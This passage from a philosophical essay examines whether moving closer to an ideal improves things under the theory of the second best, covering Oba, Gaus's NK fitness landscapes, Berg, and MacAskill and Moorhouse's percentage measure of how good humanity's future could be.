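Lipsey and Lancaster's proof does not cover moral rules that give one value absolute priority over another, because it assumes that enough of one thing can offset a small loss of another. Taken strictly, the rule that society should meet basic needs before equalizing political rights is one of these, because it implies that no gain in political equality could make up for any unmet need. Goodin notes that a strict order of priority works like a single criterion, since only the highest-ranking value on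 which the options differ affects the choice. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for strict priorities than for views that balance values, but strict priorities have other well-known problems. For example, few people would sacrifice all political equality to meet the last small need of one more citizen.

### If basic goods are separable

Goodin suggests in his footnote that second-best problems might not arise for values if they were independent of each other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz develops this idea in the blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. He accepts the theorem but thinks it shows little about whether we should generally try to get close to an ideal. He observes that the variables in the theorem interact, which suggests that they are not basic goods (things that are valuable in themselves).

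Schwarz assumes that basic goods are additively separable:

V = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

He also assumes that having more of a basic good is always better than having less. If the ideal is unachievable, we should still make the sum as high as we can, even if this means accepting less of one good to get more of another. He concludes, with some hesitation, that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal, as long as we measure closeness in basic goods.

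The assumption that more is better is fairly safe. If extra income stops benefiting people or makes them miserable, we can say that income was only a means to something else. It is more doubtful that basic goods are separable, but the conclusion would not follow even if they were.

The revised version of Wiens's model meets both of Schwarz's assumptions. As with xyz, we can replace efs with a sum of logarithms without changing the ranking, as long as none of the three values is zero. Each term in the sum rises as society gets more of that value. Yet if we measure the straight-line distance from the ideal, the society that keeps f = 2e² is 0.146 away and the second best is 0.151 away, so the closer society is worse. If we instead add up the differences in e, f and s, the second best is closer, at 0.213 against 0.228. Schwarz's argument does not specify which measure to use.

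The argument goes wrong when it moves from making each good's value as high as possible to making it as close as possible to the ideal. The two are the same only if the ideal contains the maximum amount of every good. In the revised model it doesn't, because the basic constraint forces a compromise. The ideal has 0.5 of full freedom and the second best has 0.6. The extra freedom makes society better in one respect while moving it away from the ideal.

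Schwarz could reply that his ideal is different. He describes it as the state that maximizes every term of the sum at once, which in this model means complete freedom, equality and security. That state can reasonably be called an ideal, but it isn't what Lipsey and Lancaster meant by an optimum.

Even with an ideal of this kind, closeness is hard to define. In the village council's choice, the doctor comes out closer than the library and the pool only if we weight each good by its value. Schwarz's measure would then have to be the total shortfall in value, or

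[V₁(ideal) − V₁(actual)] + … + [Vₙ(ideal) − Vₙ(actual)]

which is just the value of the ideal minus the value of the actual state. It is certainly true that the best achievable state has the smallest shortfall, but this is only another way of saying that it has the highest value.

Schwarz's assumptions imply that a society with at least as much of every basic good as another, and more of at least one, is better, whatever weights the goods have. This extends Estlund's Superset principle to amounts, and it means that there are no reversals on the way to an ideal that contains the most of every good. A reformer who could increase security without reducing freedom or equality would not need to worry about hidden interactions. But like Hammerton and Patra's rule, the principle does not determine whether a freer society is better than a more equal one.

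### Organic unities

The best-known reason to doubt that basic goods are separable comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. The idea may not have been new, as Thomas Hurka's *Moore in the Middle* (2003) quotes an early verdict that it was just "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth."

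Moore's main example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. He thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees has little value, and so does awareness by itself, but that appreciating beauty is one of the greatest goods. If the object and the awareness are each worth 1 alone but 10 together, the whole is worth 8 more than the sum of its parts.

This is less of a problem for Schwarz than it seems, because he needs only a ranking. Adding either beauty or awareness is an improvement, whether or not the other is present. A sum that gave each 1 point would therefore rank the four possible combinations correctly, although it would greatly understate how good the combination of both is.

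Moore's remarks on punishment are more damaging. He thought two evils could form a whole less bad than one of them alone, as when a wrongdoer suffers for a crime.

| | Nobody suffers | Someone suffers |
|---|---|---|
| No crime | 0 | −4 |
| Crime | −10 | −8 |

In the table, suffering makes things worse if there has been no crime, but the criminal's suffering makes things better if there has been one. No sum with one term for crime and one for suffering can give this ranking, because the term for suffering would have to be negative in the top row and positive in the bottom row. The ideal has no crime and no suffering, yet once a crime has happened, sparing the criminal lowers the value from −8 to −10, even though it meets one more of the ideal's conditions. The example doesn't depend on institutions or other surface attributes.

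Many people would reject the numbers. Someone who thinks that suffering is always bad in itself, and that punishment is justified only when it prevents further crimes, would rate the punished crime lower than the unpunished one, other things being equal. Whether basic goods are separable therefore depends on which moral views are true, so Schwarz cannot assume separability.

Adding to the list of goods can also restore separability. If a crime counts as −10 and suffering as −4, with a further +6 if the suffering is deserved, the sums match every number in the table. Moore's account has this form, since he held that each part keeps its value inside the whole and that the whole has a further value of its own. So organic unities refute separability only for the shorter list of goods.

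Goodin notes that specialists in decision analysis, who help organizations with several goals choose between options, routinely add terms to their models to keep the goals independent. Ralph Keeney, one such specialist, took any failure of independence as a sign that the list of objectives was incomplete. Goodin complains that such models rule out interactions by definition, and Räikkä suspects that they are misleading for the same reason. If we may add a term for every combination of goals that interact, no moral view could conflict with separability, and we learn nothing about what is valuable by assuming it.

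Even with the longer list, the best achievable state need not be the one closest to the ideal. The ideal contains no deserved suffering, because it contains no crime. A state with an unpunished crime differs from the ideal only in the crime, while a state with a punished crime also differs in the suffering and the desert, yet the punished crime is less bad. Schwarz's other kind of ideal, with the best possible amount of everything on the list, would have no crime, no suffering and plenty of deserved suffering. No state of affairs could be like that, and it is hard to say what being close to it would mean.

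## How far closeness to an ideal can guide reform

The examples of the heart patient's pills, the polluting monopoly and the punished crime each show that moving closer to an ideal can make things worse, but not how often this happens. Reformers need to know the frequency, because a rule that rarely fails, and never fails badly, is still worth following.

### Four warnings

The political philosopher Oba, who defends approximation, distinguishes four claims that its critics might be making.

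| Warning | What it claims about choosing the option most like the ideal |
|---|---|
| Very strong | It never produces the best available result |
| Strong | It is likely to miss the best available result |
| Moderate | It occasionally misses the best available result |
| Weak | It does not necessarily produce the best available result |

A single counterexample establishes only the weak warning, which Oba thinks has little practical importance. He remarks that aliens might invade the Earth too, but ordinary public policy can ignore that possibility. Goodin's phrase "firm cautions" and Wiens's "stiff anti-approximation warning" suggest that they believe at least the moderate version, but Oba objects that they have argued only for the weak one.

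Oba says that critics need examples of failures that are both common and hard to avoid to establish the moderate warning. He thinks their examples are neither common nor hard to avoid. Buyers who know why they want a Rolls-Royce will not settle for a silver Toyota, and a government that knows how education, health and employment affect each other can plan them together.

One of Wiens's examples compares two societies that protect basic liberties and fair opportunity equally well. The first also satisfies Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Its poorest members are slightly better off than the second's, but it is much more unequal. Wiens finds it deeply counterintuitive to rank the first society higher because it is closer to Rawls's ideal. Oba answers that Rawls would also rank it higher, since he judges inequality by its effects on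 the worst off, including on their self-respect. If so, the example is an objection to Rawls's theory of justice, and we learn little from it about approximation.

Oba is right that the philosophers' examples are mostly invented or conjectural, but economics has better ones. Fowlie and her coauthors' study of carbon pricing in the cement industry gives some support to the moderate warning, at least for concentrated industries. Nobody has comparable evidence on either side for whole political systems.

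### Choosing what to resemble

Oba proposes "sophisticated approximation". Reformers choose which features of the ideal to imitate and which of them to treat as a single bundle. They then make society more like the ideal in those respects step by step, and revise their choices as they learn.

Reformers who judge closeness to an ideal should at least consider relations as well as separate attributes. An atom resembles the solar system because small parts orbit a large core in both, though the two have no attributes in common. Similarly, someone comparing wines should consider the balance of tannin, acidity and sweetness. Considering relations helps in judging wine, but Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem still applies, because a ratio condition is itself a relation. The planner who kept y = z lost value by preserving that relation.

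As a further test, Oba asks whether closeness to the ideal in the chosen features correlates with value. He imagines that Americans agree on the German system of co-determination, in which workers help to govern companies, as their economic ideal. They cannot copy it fully, but they believe that resemblance to it has a correlation of about 0.7 with desirability. Some reforms will disappoint them, but they can reasonably expect a long series of reforms to help. They can use common sense to see that they should copy the bargaining power of German workers and ignore German punctuality. Where common sense is not enough, they need some knowledge of which features cause the results they want.

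The correlation between closeness to the ideal and value is useful when reformers know how well a few arrangements work and want to judge others. They could not estimate it without knowing some of the values, and they would have no use for it if they already knew the value of every option.

Closeness to the ideal may also correlate with how feasible the ideal is, because existing institutions tend to make similar ones easier to adopt. It may also correlate with how much people know about the ideal, because living under something similar can show them how it would work. Oba expects closeness to correlate more strongly with feasibility and knowledge than with value. He concludes that a reform can be worthwhile even if it makes society worse for now, provided that it makes the ideal achievable or people learn enough about the ideal from it.

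Oba's view, like Ng's argument from ignorance, makes the ideal a default for people who cannot calculate the best policy. But Oba, unlike Ng, allows them to abandon it whenever they expect it to do badly.

### Whether a positive correlation is enough

According to Oba, the correlations "just have to beat coin-tossing", because any positive correlation will move society in the right direction over time, despite some setbacks. This is too optimistic, as a five-step reform program can show.

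| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The correlation between steps completed and value is about 0.49, even though every step except the last makes things worse. If the fifth step is impossible, the correlation among the remaining options is −1, and the reformers should stay where they are. They therefore need to know the correlation among the options they can reach, which often don't include the ideal.

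Another problem is that reforms which usually succeed can still do harm on average. If 98 reforms in 100 gain 1 and the other two lose 60, the average result is a loss of 0.22. A government that tried 20 such reforms would have about a two-thirds chance of avoiding any large loss, and its record would look excellent. A correlation estimated from that record would leave out the rare losses that make the average negative.

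Irreversible losses are harder still, because later steps cannot make up for them. If a society is worth 10, and each reform adds 1 but carries a 2 percent chance of a permanent collapse to 0, the first reform is worth the risk, since it raises the expected value from 10 to 10.78. Once the society is worth 49, another reform offers a 98 percent chance of 50, so the expected value stays at 49. Beyond that point, each reform lowers the expected value, because the society has more to lose. Fewer than half of the societies that started at 10 would reach 49 without collapsing.

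Oba sensibly advises reformers to take another route when they foresee a considerable risk of major failure. But the advice only helps if they can foresee that risk, and they cannot learn how badly a particular step might turn out from a correlation between resemblance to the ideal and value. Reformers who cannot foresee the risk can still reduce it by trying a change in one region first, or by passing laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

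### Rugged landscapes

Oba's correlation is probably weaker when the parts of a society interact more. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus explores this idea in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as places in a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. Walking uphill always leads to the ideal if the landscape is a single smooth hill, but in a rugged landscape it may lead to a minor peak.

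The picture comes from evolutionary biology. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) traces it to Sewall Wright, who described "fitness landscapes" in 1932. Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues made it precise in the late 1980s with the NK model. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) sets out the model's history and mathematics.

The model has N features, each of which is either present or absent. In biology they are genes, but here they can be institutions. Each feature contributes to the value of the whole, and its contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other features. The value of an option is the average contribution:

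V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

The model draws a random number, for instance between 0 and 1, for every combination of the K + 1 states that affect a contribution.

If K is 0, no feature affects any other, which is a form of separability. *Models of Extinction* explains that someone who changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements will then reach the best option from any starting point. If K is N − 1, every feature affects every contribution, so changing one feature redraws them all. The values of neighboring options, which differ in a single feature, are then unrelated.

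Between these extremes, changing one feature redraws its own contribution and those of the features it affects, which makes K + 1 contributions on average. Neighboring options share the rest. The correlation between their values is therefore

ρ = 1 − (K + 1)/N

With ten features, ρ is 0.9 if K is 0, 0.6 if K is 3, and 0 if K is 9. Published versions of this formula differ. *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes* uses the same reasoning but gives (N − K)/N, which leaves out the changed feature's own contribution. When K is 9, that version gives 0.1 even though all ten contributions change. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* also reports errors in earlier formulas. The pattern of interactions does not affect the correlation, according to *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (2013), although it can affect the number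 of peaks.

The same reasoning covers options that differ in several features. If there are ten features and K is 3, a contribution has a 6/10 chance of not depending on the first changed feature and, if it doesn't, a 5/9 chance of not depending on the second. The correlation for two changes is the product, 1/3. The table gives the results for ten features.

| Features that differ | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 9 |
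|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |

These correlations partly support Oba. If the average option is worth 0.5, the ideal is worth 0.8 and K is 3, an option that differs from the ideal in one feature is worth roughly 0.68 on average, and one that differs in two is worth roughly 0.60. Getting closer to the ideal therefore helps on average, but an option that differs in five features is worth about 0.51, hardly more than one chosen at random. In this model, resemblance to the ideal is a useful guide only for societies that are already close to it, which are the ones that least need reform.

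Interactions also create more peaks. If K is 9, each option has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten of its neighbors, so about 93 of the 1,024 options are peaks. Only one of these is the ideal. A reformer who changed one feature at a time and accepted only improvements would probably get stuck on another peak.

Gaus calls the resulting dilemma The Choice. It is between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice", as quoted in the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), and the pursuit of an ideal that may lie in another direction. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there.

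Gaus considers The Choice almost unavoidable if institutions interact as the model assumes, though he accepts that people can dispute the assumptions. Wiens (2017) objects that a metaphor can "illuminate but also blind". He says a thermostat is a helpful model of how vaccination rates respond to disease rates, but anyone who took it as a complete account of public health would overlook budgets and local culture. Similarly, the image of a climber could make us overlook the many people in a society who disagree about which changes are improvements.

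The NK model also draws its contributions at random, whereas people often design institutions to work together. Nobody knows what K would be for a political system. Political theorists have nothing like biologists' growing body of empirical work on how populations move through real fitness landscapes, which Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) review in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*.

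Ruggedness also depends on how many features reformers can change in one step. A legislature, for example, can change welfare law and immigration law in the same bill. If reformers can change up to two features at once, each option has 55 neighbors instead of ten, and the expected number of peaks at K = 9 falls from about 93 to about 18. This supports Oba's advice to bundle institutions that interact, but reformers then have more than five times as many neighbors to assess.

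### Rivals to approximation

Some critics of approximation recommend other ways to choose reforms. Goodin advises choosing policies that are robust to changes in what is feasible. For example, a town might want a tram but be able to afford only a wider road or a bus lane. The road might move more people this year, but the town could later lay tracks in the bus lane. Goodin would count this in favor of the bus lane, since a town cannot rebuild its streets every time its budget changes.

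Oba replies that this is just approximation with a longer time horizon. He is right that his view can take future options into account, but Goodin's rule does not depend on resemblance to an ideal. A policy could be robust because it keeps many options open, including some that look nothing like the ideal.

Estlund proposes "countervailing deviation", in which we ask what value is lost when part of an ideal is missing and whether a further departure from the ideal could restore it. His example is a limit on campaign spending. An ideal society would not need to restrict political speech in this way, but where wealth is very unequal, a limit may give poorer citizens a fairer chance to influence politics. The subsidy to the polluting monopolist likewise adds a second departure from the ideal to the first.

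Oba suspects that such cases are rare and that we can usually describe them as approximating a different ideal. A spending limit, for instance, brings society closer to an ideal of equal political influence. But we could redescribe almost any reform this way once we knew it worked. To choose the right description beforehand, a reformer would have to understand what the missing part of the original ideal did, which is what Estlund recommends asking.

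The most direct alternative is to compare the available options one by one, without any ideal. Sen points out that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which mountain is the highest. Oba objects that this approach might recommend introducing a policy one year and abolishing it the next, that it might lead a society to an arrangement better than any similar one but worse than some very different ones, and that examining every option afresh takes a great deal of work.

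Consistent reform does little good if it heads in the wrong direction, and a careful comparison of reforms would take into account the disruption of changing course. A series of small improvements can end at an outcome that no further small change would improve, even though a better one exists. But where there are many such outcomes, a distant ideal may give too little guidance to avoid them. The strongest of the three objections to comparing reforms is that it takes effort. Even if an ideal cannot settle which reform is best, it may suggest which ones to examine first.

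### What aiming at an ideal requires

Reformers can aim at an ideal without assuming that every step toward it is an improvement. Wiens argues that the theory of second best gives little reason to reject ideals as long-term targets. The theorem applies only when one of the ideal's principles goes unmet, so critics would need general evidence that this will always happen, which they lack.

Many philosophers say that an ideal is the right target even if it is unreachable, because getting as close to it as possible would still be best. Wiens thinks the theorem undermines this argument, which leaves them two ways to defend the ideal as a target. They can give credible evidence that society is sufficiently likely to achieve it, which requires a causal analysis of what keeps present institutions in place and whether any available reform would change them. Or they can predict where an attempt to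 approximate the ideal would lead, and show that this outcome is better than the feasible alternatives.

In Wiens's view, the second option makes the ideal redundant. Once a comparison has identified the best feasible outcome, its resemblance to the ideal gives us no further reason to pursue it. This is correct if the comparison is complete, but when time and information are short, as Oba assumes, people may still use an ideal to decide what to compare.

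In *The Best and the Rest*, a draft book, Wiens (2024) argues for the stronger position that models of ideal societies give us no reason to accept one claim about what we should do over another, although they can help clarify what we mean by words like "freedom" and "equality". He presents this as a working assumption that theorists should accept until someone refutes it.

Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, replies that critics of ideals also have a second-best problem. Scientists have proposed seeding the oceans with iron to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. We would prefer a society without iron in its oceans to an otherwise similar one with it. But seeding might be the best way to limit climate change, and Berg thinks we need a goal to see this.

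Berg's example shows that comparisons must look ahead, but not that they need an ideal, because a comparison that included the future climate of both societies would give the right answer. She concedes that a lesser goal, such as reducing some of the harm from climate change, could guide this decision. But she worries that a society with only lesser goals might reach one and then be unable to go further.

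Because people disagree about justice, Berg does not expect them to agree on a complete ideal. She suggests building a partial one from concrete features that they accept for different reasons. People may agree to protect endangered species, for example, whether they care about the animals themselves or about their usefulness to humans. They would then check how the agreed features would interact and revise the list as knowledge improves. Someone building a partial ideal in the 1990s might have included civil unions for same-sex couples. Berg regards this as a mistake, but one that would still have been a useful step toward marriage equality.

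Berg's proposal depends heavily on checking how the features interact. Popular agreement on each of ten features is not evidence that they would work well together, and a list of concrete features is the kind of description that leads to second-best problems. Berg recognizes this and asks for empirical work on how the features fit together. Her proposal makes agreement easier but still requires much of the causal knowledge that Wiens asks for.

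Expecting to revise an ideal also weakens the case for making sacrifices to reach it. Karl Popper objected that it is futile to move toward an ultimate political aim that may change considerably on the way, since the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim. This objection matters a great deal when people accept a loss now for a goal they may later abandon, but it matters little when each step is an improvement in itself, as civil unions were.

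### Nearness in value and nearness on the path

An arrangement can be nearly as good as the ideal and still be a poor starting point for reaching it. In Oba's example, the best of three welfare systems is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount. The second best is a German-style social state, and the worst is a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and gives them less as they earn more. The social state is closer to the basic income in value, but the negative income tax is closer in structure and may be easier to turn into a basic income.

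Suppose a year under the three systems is worth 10, 7 and 5 respectively. A country that now has the social state is planning for the next 30 years. If it keeps its present system, it has a 10 percent chance of adopting a basic income after ten years. The first ten years are worth 70, and the remaining 20 are worth 7.3 each on average, for a total of 216.

If the country switches to the negative income tax, the first ten years are worth only 50. If the basic income then proves unattainable and the country cannot go back, it is left with 5 a year. The switch is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a basic income from 10 percent to more than 66 percent. If the country can return to the social state after a failed attempt, a chance of just over 43 percent is enough.

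## What a fraction of the best achievable future measures

In Oba's example, a year under the German-style social state is worth 7 and a year under a basic income is worth 10, so we could call the social state 70 percent as good. The philosopher William MacAskill rates the whole future of humanity in this way in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays to which Fin Moorhouse also contributed. He argues that people could survive the arrival of advanced AI, become enormously rich and still achieve only a small fraction of the value they could have.

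### Surviving and flourishing

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, which humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 percent. They attach no special importance to these thresholds. On their scale, going from 10 to 20 percent is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 percent.

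MacAskill separates two ways of improving the future: increasing Surviving and increasing Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or an AI takeover. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion report from the research group that published the essays, approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving times Flourishing (S × F).

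To illustrate, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will be worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views.

| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Make survival certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Make every surviving future a best feasible one | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72% |

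The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. The ratio of the two gains, S(1 − F)/[F(1 − S)], is very sensitive to the estimates. It is 361 if S is 95 percent and F is 5 percent, and 9,801 if S is 99 percent and F is 1 percent.

These figures compare the room for improvement, not how much a given amount of money or effort could achieve. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that Flourishing is hard to improve, and he claims only that work on it is comparable in priority to work on survival. The calculation also assumes that futures rescued from catastrophe would be as good as the others. He thinks they would probably be worse, because a world that needs rescuing is more likely to be badly coordinated. If they were worth 5 percent instead of 10, making survival certain would gain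 only 1 percent.

A Flourishing figure of 10 percent is also an average. It could mean that every surviving future is worth 10 percent, or that one in ten is worth 100 percent and the rest are worth nothing.

### The zero point and the scale

The value of a future is like temperature, in that different scales can start from different zeros, so a percentage means nothing until somebody fixes two points on the scale. A day at 30°C is at 30 percent of the boiling point of water in Celsius, but at 41 percent in Fahrenheit, where the same temperature is 86°F. Weight doesn't have this problem. If one brick weighs half as much as another, it does so in any unit, because every scale of weight starts from the same zero.

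Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. By extinction they mean that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value replaces it. They place other futures between these points by comparing them with gambles, a method that comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Suppose a future is worth 30 percent. Having it for certain is then exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, because

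0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

If a moral view ranks a future, had for certain, above a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, then on that view it is worth more than 30 percent as much as the best feasible future. Similarly, a future is mostly-great only if having it for certain is at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

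This gives a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one option is than another and not just which is better. The method works for a moral view that can compare any two gambles and that meets a few consistency conditions. One such condition is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views don't meet these requirements, for instance because they treat certain outcomes as impossible to compare. On such a view, a future may have no percentage.

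The gamble is used only for measurement. Someone can think a gamble with humanity's survival would be the better prospect and still think it wrong to impose that risk on other people.

The percentage depends on which future is assigned a value of zero. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a terrible future −100, a merely decent future 20, the best feasible future 100, and the future being evaluated 30.

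| Future set at zero | Extinction | Future worth 30 | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| The merely decent future | −25% | 12.5% | 100% |
| The terrible future | 50% | 65% | 100% |

If the terrible future were the zero, the future worth 30 would count as mostly great, and even extinction would score 50 percent. But moving the zero doesn't change how the futures rank or which gambles are worth taking.

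Changing which future counts as zero does not affect the ratio between MacAskill's two gains, but it makes the formula S × F wrong. If the terrible future is worth zero, extinction is worth 50 percent and a surviving future in his illustration is worth 55 percent. Making survival certain then gains 1 percent of the best feasible value and perfecting Flourishing gains 36 percent, which is still 36 times as much. But S × F gives 44 percent, while the expected value is 54 percent, because the formula leaves out the futures in which humanity does not survive. Leaving them out is correct only if they are worth zero.

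Extinction also covers many possible outcomes. A painless end next year and an end after a million happy years both reduce the population to zero, but they differ greatly in value. Moorhouse and MacAskill specify near-term extinction when they introduce the gambles, and the scale needs a definition of extinction at least that specific.

The fraction depends on the top of the scale as much as the bottom. In the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, this discovery raised the estimated value of the best feasible future by a factor of more than a billion. It lowered the estimated fraction for any future confined to our solar system by the same factor, although nobody living in that future would be any worse off.

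Moorhouse warned in 2026 that describing a future as one hundred-thousandth as good as the best feasible one may suggest that it is barren or hollow, when it could be far better than the world today. Suppose today's way of life, continued for as long as humanity lasts, is worth 1, a happy and peaceful world is worth 1,000, and the best feasible future is worth 100 million. The happy world is then a thousand times as good as continuing as we are, but only 0.001 percent as good as the best feasible future.

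### A share of value is not a share of features

MacAskill's fraction measures a future's value, not how many of the ideal's features it has. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that getting nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number right does not connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. The call may be worth nothing to you even though 90 percent of the number was right.

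Measuring futures this way is consistent with second-best theory. The measure needs a value function, a zero and a best feasible option, and Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem also assumes a value function and an ideal. If we set zero at no output, the four cases in the polluting monopoly example score 96 percent with neither of the ideal's conditions met, 75 percent with only the tax, 64 percent with only competition and 100 percent with both.

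The theory of the second best implies that we can't count how many of an ideal future's features another future has and infer what fraction of the ideal's value it achieves. A future with nine of the ideal's ten features need not be worth 90 percent as much as the ideal, and it may be worth no more than a future with eight.

A low score means that there is much to gain, but the theory also implies that we can't infer from the score which change would gain it. Two futures might each be worth 35 percent, one because of a single serious flaw and the other because of ten small ones that people would have to correct together. A high score doesn't show which change to make next either, since the polluting monopoly at 96 percent gets worse if the government introduces either half of the ideal alone. MacAskill's comparison of Surviving and Flourishing avoids both mistakes because it uses the fraction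 only to estimate how much could be gained.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a single flaw could destroy most of a future's value. They list many ways this might happen even if everyone gets most of what they want. People might treat conscious digital beings as property, or fill the galaxy with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too. They might create a small population when a large one would have been far better, or the reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reasonable moral views disagree so much that often no choice would be safe according to all of them, and they don't claim to know the right answers.

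They represent this fragility by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

A factor might be the happiness, freedom or diversity of the people in that future. Here are some results for ten factors.

| Scores | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
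| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The future with one serious flaw has a higher average score than the future with ten small ones, but it is worth less than a third as much. If value were the average score, each of the last three futures would be worth about 90 percent of the best achievable future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider five independent factors whose scores are random, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 0.48. Their official definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 here. Measured against that, the average future is worth about 5 percent, and only about 6 futures in 1,000 are mostly-great.

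They support the model with two analogies. First, personal wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were a product of several causes, with a few people doing well on all of them and becoming hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Second, a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the happiest. The depression analogy is more relevant because it concerns how good something is, whereas the causes of wealth multiply for economic reasons. But it is a large step from one person's wellbeing to the value of a civilization, in which some people can flourish while others do not.

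The numbers also depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. Dividing one factor into two, each with its own random score, halves the expected value, and there is no obvious way to decide how many factors a future has. The scores may not be independent, since a society that reasons well about population might also reason well about digital beings. If all five scores were always equal, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high, although no single factor would be better on average.

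*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, makes two criticisms of the model. One is that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering animals across the universe. This is true of the model, though the scale itself allows negative numbers.

The other criticism is that the argument proves more than MacAskill admits. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one, and work on Flourishing would be more important than work on survival even if it hardly ever succeeded. With random scores, 66 factors are enough to make the average value about 10⁻²⁰. But that figure is relative to a future that is perfect in every respect. The best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, would also be very imperfect, with a value of about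 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the average future would be worth about 0.3 percent as much. With 200 factors this definition no longer works, because nearly all the expected value lies in the best one in 10,000 futures and the average is higher than the value at the 99.99th percentile.

Correcting one factor also tends to do less good when there are many. Making one of ten random factors perfect doubles the expected value, but only from about 0.001 to 0.002.

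### Fragility without reversal

In the product model, increasing one factor never lowers V, because V changes in proportion to the product of the other factors, which is never negative. More freedom may therefore add almost no value to a future where nobody is happy, but it cannot make that future worse. Estlund's Superset principle holds as long as no factor is zero, because a future that is at least as good in every respect, and better in one, then has a higher value.

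In this model, reformers can simply look for the lowest factor, because a small increase is worth most there. If nine factors are at 1 and the tenth is at 0.1, raising the tenth to 0.2 doubles the value of the future. Reformers don't need to worry that the other nine were compensating for the low one, as the monopolist's high price compensated for its pollution.

But the three-good economy also had value xyz, and it had a reversal because its goods competed for the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that their factors are relatively independent. If greater safety reduced freedom, for example, the ideal would balance the two, and keeping that balance could be a mistake once something else had gone wrong. So the absence of reversals depends both on the factors being multiplied and on whether people can improve one without damaging another.

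Fragility also differs from reversal in that it depends on the scale we choose. Suppose we replace the product of ten factors with its tenth root. Every future keeps its rank, but the future with all ten factors at 0.9 now scores 0.9, and the one with nine at 1 and one at 0.1 scores 0.79, so neither seems fragile. A reversal remains under any such change of scale, because taking pill A alone still ranks below taking nothing.

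Only gambles can settle which of these scales is right. If a perfect score is the best feasible future, the product implies that having all ten factors at 0.9 for certain is about as good as a 35 percent chance of perfection and a 65 percent chance of extinction. The tenth root implies that it is as good as a 90 percent chance of perfection and a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse the first gamble even if they accepted the product's ranking of futures. To show that value is fragile, we therefore have to list the ways a future could go wrong and also show that each flaw reduces its value by as much as the product implies.

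### Yudkowsky's single blow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made an earlier and more dramatic claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human values. He imagined a mind that had nearly all of those values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might spend the rest of time replaying a single perfected experience. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness to enjoy them.

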